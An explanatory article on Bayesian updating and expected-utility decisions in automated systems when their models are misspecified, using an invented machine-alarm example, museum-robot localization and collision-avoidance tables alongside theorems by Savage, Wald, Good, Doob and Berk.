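# Bayesian Updating and Decisions by Automated Systems When the Model Is Wrong

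## Updating, deciding and misspecified models

Bayesian updating revises probabilities as evidence arrives, and expected utility maximisation uses those probabilities to choose an action. Engineers build both rules into automated systems that must act on noisy information, such as robots that track their own position, equipment that warns pilots of a collision, and monitors that shut a machine down when a fault looks likely. Both rules rely on a model, which is the set of hypotheses available to the system, each assigning probabilities to what the system may observe. Together, the rules have strong guarantees if one of those hypotheses is true, but often none is. The system can then calculate everything correctly and still act badly, and statisticians, economists and AI researchers disagree about the remedy.

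### Bayes' rule and expected utility

For a hypothesis $H$ and data $E$, Bayes' rule is

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

$P(H)$ is the prior, the belief before the data. $P(E \mid H)$ is the likelihood, the probability of the data if $H$ is true. $P(H \mid E)$ is the posterior, the belief after the data. The denominator $P(E)$ is the sum of likelihood times prior over every hypothesis in the model. Dividing by it makes the posteriors sum to one, even if every hypothesis in the model fits the data badly.

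In an invented example, a machine has a 2% probability of a fault before each run. An alarm sounds in 90% of faulty runs and 5% of normal ones. In a thousand runs, that gives 20 faults, 18 of them with an alarm, and 980 normal runs, 49 of them with an alarm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides updating into two steps, first setting the probability of every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then scaling up the rest by a common factor. Here, hearing the alarm rules out the 933 silent runs and leaves 67. Of these, 18 are faulty, so the posterior probability of a fault is 18/67, or about 27%. This is lower than most people guess from a 90% detection rate, because normal runs are much more common than faulty ones.

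Whether 27% is enough to stop the machine depends on the stakes. The expected utility of an action $A$ is the average value of its possible outcomes $o$, weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o).$$

The system chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. Suppose that stopping the machine loses 10 whether or not there is a fault, running a faulty machine loses 100, and running a sound one loses nothing. After an alarm, the expected loss is about 27 from running and 10 from stopping, so the system stops the machine. Without an alarm, the probability of a fault is 2 in 933 and the expected loss from running is about 0.2, so the system runs it. The two actions have equal expected loss when the probability of a fault is 10%.

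Philosophers still argue over whether rational agents should maximize expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but lists four challenges to it: infinite values, goods that can't be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Most of these would arise even for an agent with a perfect model of the world, so they are largely separate from the problem of misspecified models.

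### Belief states

The alarm example has one observation and one decision. Most automated systems face a stream of observations about a world that changes as they act, and they carry a belief state from one moment to the next: a full set of probabilities over the situations the system might be in. ("Belief" here means only those stored numbers.)

*Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 2011) describes a filter that tracks a robot's position on a map. For example, a robot may start somewhere in a corridor with several doors, and the filter gives every position equal probability. When the sensors detect a door, the filter raises the probability next to every door and lowers it elsewhere, though not to zero, because sensors err. When the robot moves a metre forward, the peaks in probability shift by a metre and blur a little, because wheels slip.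 The sensors then detect a door again. Only one of the shifted peaks is next to a door, so most of the probability is now in one place.

Two updates do all of this. When a sensor reading $s$ arrives, the filter multiplies the belief in each location $l$ by the likelihood of the reading there and rescales with a constant $\alpha$:

$$Bel(l) \leftarrow \alpha\,P(s \mid l)\,Bel(l).$$

That is Bayes' rule, with yesterday's posterior as today's prior. When the robot makes a movement $a$, the filter adds up all the ways of having arrived at $l$ from some earlier location $l'$:

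$$Bel(l) \leftarrow \sum_{l'} P(l \mid a, l')\,Bel(l').$$

The system must keep track of a large number of possible positions. Fox and colleagues count 7.2 million for a space of 30 by 30 metres, with cells of 15 centimetres and angles in steps of two degrees.

Aircraft collision avoidance involves decisions as well as updating. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that the designers of ACAS X, a family of such systems, set a large penalty for a collision and a smaller one for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory to the pilot. A computer calculates the long-run value of each manoeuvre in each situation in advance, allowing for pilots who respond slowly and intruding aircraft that turn unexpectedly. According to *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022), the aircraft carries the resulting table and takes its advisories from it in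 flight, where measurements of the situation are uncertain. As in the alarm example, the trade-off is between a small certain penalty and a small chance of a large one.

### What misspecified means

Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, gives the standard definition. A model is correctly specified if some hypothesis in it matches the process that generates the data, and misspecified if none does. Misspecification differs from ordinary uncertainty, in which one of the hypotheses is true but the system does not yet know which. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) formally separates the two, with one parameter for a decision-maker's attitude to uncertainty within the model and another for the fear that the model is misspecified.

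The robots Rhino and Minerva, which gave tours in crowded museums, illustrate the definition. Their maps contained walls and exhibits but no people. Fox and colleagues replayed 4.8 hours of Rhino's sensor logs from peak hours, when visitors corrupted more than half of the readings for long stretches. They counted the position as lost when the estimate was more than 45 centimetres off for at least 20 seconds. With the plain filter, the position was lost 26.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% on logs recorded when the museum was closed.

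The filter failed because it treated the sensor readings as independent given the robot's position, although a crowd distorts dozens of readings together. Its likelihoods already allowed for an occasional unknown obstacle, but multiplying them across all the distorted readings gave more and more probability to a wrong position. Including every visitor's position in the belief state would have restored the independence, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables to be estimated. Designers often know that a model is misspecified and keep it because the complete one would take too much computation to run.

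Fox and colleagues instead made the robots discard suspect readings. One version kept only readings that confirmed the current belief; another threw out readings that were almost certainly shorter than the map predicted. Either version cut the time the robot was lost to just over 1%. The first works well as long as the belief is right, but it did badly when the researchers altered the logs so that the robot in effect jumped to a new place with no record of the move. On the crowded logs, the robot was then lost 72.8% of the time with the first version, 39.5% with the plain filter and 7.8% with the second version.

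### Measuring the misfit

Statisticians usually measure how badly a hypothesis fits with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence: the average log-likelihood ratio between the true distribution $P$ and the hypothesis $Q$,

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

It is zero when the two agree, positive otherwise, and infinite if $Q$ gives zero probability to something that happens.

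If the invented machine's alarm really sounds in 20% of normal runs, not 5%, the divergence of the 5% hypothesis from the truth is $0.2\ln(0.2/0.05) + 0.8\ln(0.8/0.95)$, or about 0.14. Each normal run therefore multiplies the odds of the true rate against the assumed one by a typical factor of $e^{0.14}$, about 1.15. Over fifty runs, this compounds to a factor of roughly a thousand. Swapping the two rates, so that the truth is 5% and the hypothesis is 20%, changes the divergence to about 0.09.

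The closest hypothesis is the one with the smallest divergence from the truth, and statisticians call its parameter pseudo-true. When the model is misspecified, Bayesian updating tends to converge on this hypothesis under certain conditions.

### Four ways to be wrong

A system can have the wrong prior, the wrong likelihood, a model that leaves out something relevant, or a wrong account of what people want. Each row of the table changes one fact about the invented machine while the system stays the same. In every row, the system computes 27% and stops after the alarm sounds.

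| Error in the system | What is actually the case | True chance of a fault | Expected cost of running | Cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad prior | Faults occur in 0.5% of runs, not 2% | 8.3% | 8.3 | 10 |
| Wrong likelihood | The alarm sounds in 20% of normal runs, not 5% | 8.4% | 8.4 | 10 |
| Missing variable | A technician is testing the alarm | 2% | 2 | 10 |
| Wrong account of what people want | Stopping costs 40, not 10 | 27% | 27 | 40 |

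In all four cases it should have run. (The numbers could as easily have gone the other way: a type of fault that also disables the alarm would have the system running when it ought to stop.)

A bad prior is usually the mildest of these errors. As Jewson notes, the influence of the prior shrinks as data accumulate, whereas more data generally cannot correct a wrong likelihood. The invented system would get this benefit only if it treated the fault rate as something to learn and kept records of which runs were faulty. The exception is a prior of exactly zero, which no data can raise, so a hypothesis given that prior might as well be missing. Bayesians also disagree about what makes a prior bad. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some coherent priors would make an observer who has seen a hundred black ravens less confident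 than before that the next one will be black.

The technician's test is a piece of unmodelled information, meaning a fact that bears on the decision but has no variable or hypothesis in the system's model. During a test the alarm sounds whatever the state of the machine, so it is not evidence of a fault, and the chance of a fault stays at 2%. Over many days, such tests would raise the rate of false alarms, and the designer could adjust the likelihood to match. After an alarm, the adjusted system would still overestimate the chance of a fault on the day of a test, and it would underestimate it on all other days. The museum filter's allowance for unknown obstacles had the same weakness, since it was right on average but did not help in a crowd.

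A system with correct probabilities can still give the wrong advice if it is mistaken about what people want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives an example in which the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry without an umbrella 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. A system that has learned only which outcomes people prefer, and not by how much, can therefore recommend the wrong choice.

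### Optimal by its own beliefs, optimal in fact

When the invented system stops after an alarm, it does what expected utility recommends given its beliefs. It calculates that stopping on every alarm loses an average of 0.87 in reward per run, compared with 2 for ignoring the alarm and always running. If the true rate of false alarms is 20%, however, stopping on every alarm loses an average of 2.34. The system would then do better with no alarm, but its own calculation would not reveal this. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with always taking the action that is in fact best. Here that action is to run, so the regret is 0.34 per run.

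In *Econometrics For Decision Making*, the economist Charles Manski (2019) bases his account of modelling on the distinction between the state space, which contains all the states of the world that a planner believes possible, and the model space, the smaller or simpler set that the planner actually calculates with. Someone who uses a model acts as if the model space were the state space, which is often unavoidable. Manski objects that people then show only that a decision rule performs well if the model is true, when they should ask how it performs across all the states they consider possible, including those the model omits. He reads George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful in the same way, with a model's usefulness depending on the decision.

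The alarm example supports his claim. The system assumes a 5% rate of false alarms, but stopping remains the better choice after an alarm for any true rate up to about 16.5%, so a misspecified model can still lead to the right action.

A model that fits the data well can still lead to a bad decision. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, discuss economists who estimate a treatment's effect from a random nudge towards taking it, assuming that the effect is the same for everyone. If effects vary, the estimate can be the average effect among people who responded to the nudge, while a policy-maker who may treat everybody needs the average across the whole population. With a single nudge, the model can match the observed averages exactly and still give the wrong number. This can happen because KL divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts the data,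 and the decision may depend on something the data don't show. Andrews and colleagues find that a Bayesian would be content to act on the best-fitting value only under priors that make the misspecification negligible, and that small changes to those priors undo the result.

There are five main views on what to do about all this.

1. Keep Bayes' rule and expected utility as they are, since a posterior from a carefully built model remains a coherent basis for action and every alternative brings assumptions of its own.
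2. Change the update rule, for example with a learning rate below 1, an exponent on the likelihood that makes data move the posterior less than ordinary Bayes would.
3. Choose robustly, with actions that still give acceptable results if the truth lies somewhat outside the model.
4. Test the model against the data, and add the missing hypotheses when it fails.
5. Defer to the operator, the human who can instruct, override or stop the system and who may know what the model has no way to represent.

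## What Bayes' rule guarantees when the model is right

In the twentieth century, Bruno de Finetti, Leonard Savage, I. J. Good, Dennis Lindley and the physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that any reasoner should use Bayes' rule and expected utility as they are, and that its designers should put their effort into the model. Their argument rests on a few theorems. Some show only that a system does well when judged by its own probabilities. Others show that it does well in fact, but each of these requires a condition that ties the model to the truth.

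### Sure losses

De Finetti and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey treated a probability as a price. An agent that gives an event a probability of 0.3 should regard 30 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 100 if the event happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an agent that assigns 0.75 to a proposition and 0.30 to its negation. The agent will pay 75 for a ticket on the proposition and 30 for a ticket on the negation. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent spends 105 to get 100 back. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book. If the two probabilities added up to less than one, a bookmaker could still guarantee the agent a loss by buying the tickets from it instead of selling them.

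If an agent's betting prices break the probability axioms, a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book, which is a set of bets at those prices that guarantees the agent a loss. Obeying the axioms would be little use if the agent could still be exploited this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Kemeny and Lehman independently proved in 1955 that no finite set of such bets guarantees a loss to an agent who obeys the axioms.

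A machine that shuts down equipment may never meet a bookmaker, and an agent with incoherent prices could equally end up with bets that guarantee it a profit. The encyclopedia therefore favours reading the bets only as a way to reveal a conflict in how the agent evaluates its options. The agent rates each ticket as fair, although its own numbers imply that the package must lose money. This reading still assumes that the agent values bets by their expected payoff, which someone who doubts expected utility need not accept.

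The philosopher James Joyce reached the same conclusion in 1998 without using bets, by scoring probabilities on their distance from the truth, with true counting as 1 and false as 0. If the score is the sum of squared errors, probabilities of 0.75 for a proposition and 0.30 for its negation score 0.1525 when the proposition is true and 1.0525 when it is false. Lowering both probabilities by 0.025 reduces these scores to about 0.1513 and 1.0513, a small improvement in either case.

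These arguments cover the probabilities that an agent holds at one moment. The philosopher David Lewis devised a Dutch book against agents who plan to update by something other than Bayes' rule. Take the invented alarm system, and suppose its designers want it to react less strongly, so that an alarm moves it to a 15% probability of a fault and not to 27%. (A learning rate of about 0.75 would have this effect.) Before the run, a bookmaker who knows the plan sells the system three tickets, each at a price that it considers fair:

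- 18 for a ticket that pays 1,000 if there is both an alarm and a fault
- 251 for a ticket that pays 269 if there is no alarm
- 8 for a ticket that pays 119 if there is an alarm

The system has now paid 277. If no alarm sounds, it collects 269 and is down 8. If an alarm sounds, it collects 119 and still holds the ticket, which now simply pays 1,000 if there is a fault. Since the system now puts the probability of a fault at 15%, it will sell the ticket back for 150, which brings its total to 269 and again leaves it down 8.

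According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this Dutch book works only against an agent that commits to a deviant rule in advance, not one that departs from Bayes' rule without a plan. That exception is less useful to a machine, because its update rule is normally fixed in its code. Designers could more easily violate another requirement, which J. Dmitri Gallow notes in a 2019 abstract on PhilArchive: the theorems behind these arguments need non-trivial assumptions about what evidence the agent might receive.

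Coherence also does not require accuracy. If the true rate of false alarms is 20%, the system that assumes 5% is still safe from a Dutch book. A bookmaker who knew the true rate could take money from it on average, but not with certainty.

### From choices to probabilities

The betting arguments start with an agent that already has numbers. Savage started with choices alone. In his theory, an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world, and the agent ranks all such acts, including many that nobody could perform. Savage proved that if the ranking obeys a few axioms, the agent chooses as if it had a probability function $P$ and a utility function $U$. As Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, states the result, the agent ranks act $A$ at least as high as act $B$ exactly when

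$$\sum_s P(s)\,U(A(s)) \;\ge\; \sum_s P(s)\,U(B(s)).$$

The probabilities are unique, and the utilities are unique apart from the choice of unit and zero point.

The sure-thing principle is the axiom that critics attack most often. Suppose the system prefers stopping to running if a bearing is worn, and also if the bearing is sound. It should then stop even without knowing the state of the bearing. More generally, if two acts have the same outcome in a given state, that outcome should not affect the choice between them.

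The proof first recovers the agent's probabilities. When the agent chooses which of two events to bet on for the same prize, its choice shows which event it considers more probable. The proof then divides the world into a very large number of small events that the agent considers equally probable. The share of these that fit inside a larger event gives that event's probability. The agent's choices among gambles then fix its utilities. For example, if it is indifferent between an outcome and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst, the utility of that outcome must lie 60% of the way from the worst to the best.

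A machine may therefore contain no explicit probabilities and still maximise expected utility, provided its choices satisfy the axioms over a rich enough set of acts. If they don't, some of its choices conflict with others. But Savage's theorem places almost no limit on which probabilities the machine has. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, gives the example of a gambler who feels lucky at roulette and bets accordingly. If she bets consistently, her probabilities satisfy Savage's axioms just as well as those of someone who knows how the wheel behaves.

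### Rules that nothing beats everywhere

The statistician Abraham Wald judged decision rules by their average losses in each possible state of the world, without assuming any prior. The alarm system can choose among four simple rules, and the table gives their losses when the alarm works as the system assumes.

| Rule | Average loss if there is a fault | Average loss if there is none | Best if the prior probability of a fault is |
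|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | 100 | 0 | Below 0.6% |
| Stop only on an alarm | 19 | 0.5 | Between 0.6% and 51% |
| Always stop | 10 | 10 | Above 51% |
| Stop only on silence | 91 | 9.5 | Never |

In both states, stopping only on silence loses more than stopping only on an alarm, so nobody should use it, whatever they think of priors. Statisticians call such a rule inadmissible. Compared with any one of the others, each of the remaining three rules loses less in at least one state, and each is what a Bayesian would choose under some prior.

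*An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) showed that this holds far beyond the example. Under weak conditions, for any decision rule there is a Bayesian rule that loses no more in any state. With two states, each rule can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its losses in those states. Choosing between rules at random fills in the area between the points. The rules that no other rule beats lie along the lower-left edge of this area. Because the edge curves outwards, a straight line can touch it at any of these rules with the whole area on or above the line. The line's slope gives a ratio of prior probabilities, and the rule at that point has the lowest expected loss under that prior.

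This gave the Bayesians an argument against statisticians who distrusted priors, since those statisticians also wanted to avoid inadmissible rules. In the preface to the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) wrote that careful study of admissibility leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities, though he added that he did not mean this with mathematical finality. The argument supports choosing by expected utility more directly than any way of revising beliefs. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey calls himself a Bayesian because he maximises expected utility, as Wald's rules do, but rejects the label if it means always updating by conditioning on the evidence.

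Unlike Savage's theorem, Wald's is about real average losses, which don't depend on the system's opinions. But it covers only the states in the model and assumes the likelihoods are correct. It also places very few restrictions on priors. A system that gives a fault a 90% probability before every run will always stop, and that rule is admissible. If faults occur in 2% of runs, the system loses 10 per run, five times as much as it would by never stopping.

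### Why free evidence should help

Most people assume that more information leads to better decisions. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why it should, since a probability based on little evidence can be just as correct, relative to that evidence, as one based on a lot. Good answered him in 1967 with a short proof, which Torsell sets out.

Let $u_{ij}$ be the utility of action $j$ if hypothesis $H_i$ is true. A system that decides at once picks the action with the highest expected utility and expects

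$$\max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,u_{ij}.$$

Now suppose that it can first make a free observation with possible results $E_1, E_2$ and so on. It will update on the result and then choose the best action. Before looking, it expects

$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}.$$

In the second expression, the system picks an action separately for each result, while in the first it picks one action for all of them. Picking separately can't be worse, because the system could still pick the same action every time. It is strictly better if some result would change the decision.

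In the alarm example the system minimises costs, so the maximum becomes a minimum. Without the alarm, it always runs, at a cost of 2 per run. With the alarm, it chooses separately after an alarm and after silence. Over a thousand runs, 67 stops cost 670 and two missed faults cost 200, for an average of 0.87 per run. The system should therefore be willing to pay up to the difference, 1.13 per run, to have the alarm.

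Suppose instead that the alarm really sounds in 30% of normal runs, while the system still believes 5%. In a thousand runs there are 294 false alarms as well as the 18 true ones. The system stops 312 times, at a cost of 3,120, and the two missed faults cost another 200. The total is 3.32 per run, compared with 2 without the alarm, even though the evidence was free and the system updated on it exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

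Good's proof does not cover this case because it uses a single set of probabilities both to choose the actions and to average their outcomes. Here the system chooses with one set, but its actual average outcome depends on another, so choosing separately after each result is not guaranteed to help. The harm begins once the true rate passes about 16.5%, the point where stopping after an alarm becomes the wrong choice. A system that used the true rate of 30% would calculate an 18 in 312 chance of a fault after an alarm, about 6%, and keep running, so the alarm would neither help nor harm it.

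The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had already distinguished these two situations in 1931. In Torsell's reconstruction, she first assumes that a bettor's probabilities equal the actual frequencies of the events, in which case the bettor actually gains at least as much with more information as with less. She then drops that assumption, and more information is guaranteed only to leave the bettor's expected gain, calculated from the bettor's own probabilities, at least as high. The alarm system's 0.87 is an expectation of this kind, and 3.32 is its actual loss.

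Good's theorem has other conditions too. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends it to evidence the system is not certain of, as long as the system updates by Jeffrey's generalised form of Bayes' rule. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, the theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise probabilities, at least under the plausible existing theories of how such agents decide. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that the theorem may be false even for ordinary probabilities. In their view, it is always good to make one's action depend on the answer to a question, but looking first is rational only when it achieves that. Looking can fail to do so when it changes the facts, as when opening a machine to inspect it lets in dust.

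### Finding the truth in the long run

The results so far concern a single decision, but there is also a guarantee as data accumulate. If a model contains a finite number of hypotheses, one of them is true, and the prior gives it a nonzero probability, the posterior will converge on it. With independent observations, the odds of the true hypothesis against any rival grow exponentially, at a rate set by the rival's KL divergence from the truth.

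Suppose two alarm systems each assign probabilities to two possible false alarm rates, 5% and 20%. At first, one gives the 20% rate a 50% chance and the other gives it only a 1% chance. After a hundred normal runs with twenty alarms, both give it more than 99.9%, so their starting probabilities hardly matter any more.

In 1949 the mathematician Joseph Doob proved a much more general result. His method uses the fact that the average of a Bayesian's possible posterior probabilities tomorrow, weighted by how likely it considers each one today, equals its probability today. Any bounded quantity with this property converges. If unlimited data would reveal the true parameter, the posterior converges to that parameter, except for a set of parameter values with total prior probability zero.

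How reassuring this is depends on that exception. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) calls the exception a major drawback because the theorem does not identify the parameter values at which the posterior may fail. As *Frequentist Consistency of Bayesian Procedures* (2008) puts the result, the Bayesian is subjectively certain of converging on the truth, which is less reassuring than one might wish. In an extreme case, a system gives all its probability to a single value. Doob's theorem still applies, but the system stays wrong forever unless that value is the true one.

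*A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) argues that this criticism misses the point, because a designer can choose a better prior. If the model has finitely many parameters and the prior has positive density at every value, then any exceptions have zero volume in the parameter space, which is about as strong a guarantee as anyone could ask for with a model like the alarm's.

In models with infinitely many parameters, such as those that try to learn the whole shape of an unknown distribution, the posterior may fail to converge on the truth even if the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it. *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (2025) defends Bayes' rule in this setting by showing that, in a broad class of such models, failure requires a prior that encodes implausibly precise knowledge of the distribution the system is trying to learn. If that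 is right, a designer would be very unlikely to choose such a prior by accident. But the defence assumes that the model contains the true distribution, and a designer can easily leave it out.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem in 1962 about forecasts of the future. Let $P$ and $Q$ be two agents' probabilities over endless sequences of observations. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives the condition that every event with positive probability under $Q$ must also have positive probability under $P$. The two agents' forecasts of the entire future then become arbitrarily close, with probability one according to $Q$. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe this requirement as agreement on which events are possible. *Essays on Learning and Induction* draws the usual conclusion that two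 Bayesians who satisfy it are both certain that shared evidence will remove their disagreement.

When both agents are mistaken, this theorem only concerns their agreement with each other. But if $Q$ is the process that actually generates the data, the theorem implies that a system's forecasts merge with the true probabilities, as long as the system has not ruled out anything that can happen.

This condition is stronger than it sounds. A system that assigns probability 1 to a 5% rate of false alarms gives zero probability to the event that the long-run rate is 20%, even though it gives positive probability to every finite sequence of alarms and silences it could observe. If the true rate is 20%, that event is certain to happen, and the system's forecasts never merge with the truth.

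### Margins of error

Consistency leaves open how far the system can trust its stated uncertainty along the way. For correct models, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem answers this. It needs a model with a fixed number of parameters, likelihoods that vary smoothly with them, a true value that the data can identify, and a prior with positive, continuous density around that value. The posterior then approaches a bell curve around the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable. For a single parameter, the width of the curve is

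$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,I(\theta_0)}},$$

where $n$ is the number of observations and $I(\theta_0)$, the Fisher information, measures how much one observation reveals about the true value $\theta_0$.

The posterior approaches a bell curve because, with many observations, the log-likelihood is close to a parabola near its peak, and the exponential of a downward parabola is a bell curve. The prior has little effect because it hardly varies over the narrow range where the likelihood is substantial.

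Suppose the alarm system starts with a prior equivalent to 100 earlier normal runs with five alarms, and the true rate is 20%. After 400 more normal runs with 80 alarms, its average estimate is 85 in 500, or 17%, so the prior still keeps the estimate noticeably below the true rate. After 10,000 normal runs with 2,000 alarms, the estimate is 19.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points, and the prior's effect is small compared with the remaining uncertainty.

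The strongest guarantee about the truth is that, in a correct model with enough data, an interval to which the system gives 95% probability contains the true value in about 95% of repeated datasets. Someone who rejects priors would calculate nearly the same interval. A system with such intervals can also roughly estimate how much it would gain from collecting more data before acting. If the model is wrong, the posterior may still narrow to a bell curve, but its width need not match the real error.

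### Blaming the inputs

The defenders compare the faulty alarm to a valid argument with false premises. Such an argument can reach a false conclusion, and nobody takes this as a reason to give up logic. Jaynes thought of probability theory as an extension of logic in this sense. He built on a theorem of the physicist Richard Cox, who derived the laws of probability from a few requirements on how a reasoner grades plausibility. On this view, the system that loses 3.32 per run updated and chose correctly, but its designer gave it a false number and should correct it.

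They can add that Bayes' rule can often correct the error if the designer gives the truth some probability at the start. Lindley advised against giving any factual claim a probability of exactly zero, and named the advice after Oliver Cromwell, who had begged his opponents to think it possible that they were mistaken. Suppose the designer of the alarm system had given a 1% chance to a false-alarm rate of 30% and 99% to a rate of 5%. If the true rate is 30%, each normal run multiplies the odds in its favour by a typical factor of about 1.4. About thirty normal runs are typically enough to turn odds of 99 to 1 against the true rate into 99 to 1 in favour, so the system would soon learn to ignore the alarm, as long as somebody records which runs were normal.

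This is a good reply for errors that the designer can name. But nobody can set aside 1% for a hypothesis that nobody has thought of, and the list of hypotheses to include may be endless for a complicated machine. Savage saw this difficulty and, according to Binmore, wrote that it would be "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside what he called a small world.

Savage explained the idea with two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". His son quotes them in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), a reply to a critique of the axioms by the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a small world as one where the agent can always look before it leaps, and a large world as one with some bridges that the agent can't cross until it reaches them.

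Binmore ties the restriction to Savage's account of where good priors come from. An agent begins with rough judgements, works out what they imply for every piece of evidence it might receive, and revises them wherever they conflict. Savage once did this in public, changing his answers to a puzzle posed by the economist Maurice Allais after someone pointed out that they broke his own axioms. Bayes' rule becomes a matter of calculation only after this work is complete, and an agent can complete it only in a small world. Binmore argues that in a large world, an agent that meets an event whose implications it never examined would be foolish not to think again, and that its conclusions may then differ from those Bayes' rule would have given.

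Automated systems can face both small-world and large-world problems. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* classifies designing the shape of a tin can as a small-world problem, because geometry settles which can uses the least metal, and designing a flight control system as a large-world problem, because the operating conditions are too complex and uncertain. The designers of ACAS X did what Savage required, in a sense, when they had a computer work out the value of every manoeuvre in every modelled situation before any aircraft took off. Their table covers a small world that they constructed. The theorems assume that real flights stay within that world, but whether they do depends on how aircraft and pilots behave.

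The reply about inputs is therefore correct, but it shows only that Bayes' rule is the right way to use a model that contains the truth. An engineer usually has to choose a rule for a model that may not contain the truth, and no theorem in this section compares the rules in that case. Binmore rejects only the claim that Bayesian decision theory is the one rational way to decide in every situation. He rates it as arguably at least as good a modelling tool as any other on offer, and he does not object to a prior if similar priors have worked well in similar settings. By that standard, the designer of the alarm system could defend the 5% with records of false alarms from comparable machines.

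## Whether more data corrects a wrong model

Designers who doubt their prior usually expect the data to correct it, and the convergence theorems justify this expectation as long as one of the model's hypotheses is true. If none is true, the posterior normally still converges to the hypothesis in the model that is closest to the truth. The system then becomes nearly certain of a false hypothesis, and whether this does harm depends on the decision it has to make.

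### Converging on the closest hypothesis

In an invented example, a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but a system's model allows only two rates, 45% and 90%. The system starts by giving each a 50% probability. A head is half as likely at the 45% rate as at the 90% rate, so each head halves the odds in favour of 45%. A tail is 5.5 times as likely at the 45% rate, so each tail multiplies those odds by 5.5. After ten tosses with six heads, the odds in favour of 45% are about 14 to one. After a hundred tosses with 60 heads, they are about 360 billion to one.

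On a logarithmic scale, the average change per toss is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.45}{0.90} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.55}{0.10} \approx 0.266.$$

This is the difference between the two hypotheses' KL divergences from the truth, 0.311 for the 90% hypothesis and 0.045 for the 45% hypothesis. The same hundred tosses are good evidence against both hypotheses, since a coin with a 45% rate would give 60 or more heads only about 0.2% of the time. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, so this does not affect the posterior.

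Suppose the system bets on each toss at even odds, winning or losing 1. It gives tails a probability of 55%, so it bets on tails and calculates an expected gain of 0.10 per toss, but it loses 0.20 per toss on average. An operator who only counts heads has a 97% chance of seeing more heads than tails in the first hundred tosses. The operator would then bet on heads and gain an average of 0.20 per toss.

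The system would have made a better bet before it had any data. With equal probabilities for the two hypotheses, it gave heads an average probability of 67.5% and would have bet on heads. When the odds in favour of 45% reach 2 to 1, its forecast for heads is exactly 60%, but further tosses push the forecast lower. It switches to tails once the odds pass 8 to 1, which typically takes about eight tosses.

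*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) gave the general result that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to the hypotheses closest to the truth. With independent observations, this follows from the law of large numbers. The average log-likelihood ratio between two hypotheses approaches the difference in their KL divergences, so the odds in favour of the closer one grow exponentially.

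If several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior need not settle. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give the example of a fair coin and a model that allows only a 20% or 80% chance of heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 400 tosses, a difference of 20 between heads and tails would be unremarkable, yet it gives odds of about a trillion to one between two equally wrong hypotheses. Later tosses will eventually reverse these odds, and then reverse them again.

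Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior converges on a single hypothesis. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed that the posterior can concentrate near the hypotheses closest to the true distribution even in models with infinitely many parameters. They assume that the data are a random sample, which excludes data that depend on the system's own actions.

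### When the closest hypothesis is good enough

Suppose the system can buy a ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands heads. It values the ticket at 0.45, but the true value is 0.60. It correctly buys at prices below 0.45 and correctly refuses at prices above 0.60. It makes a mistake only at prices in between, such as 0.50, which is equivalent to betting at even odds. In a choice between two actions, the closest hypothesis leads to the wrong one only when the break-even point lies between that hypothesis and the truth.

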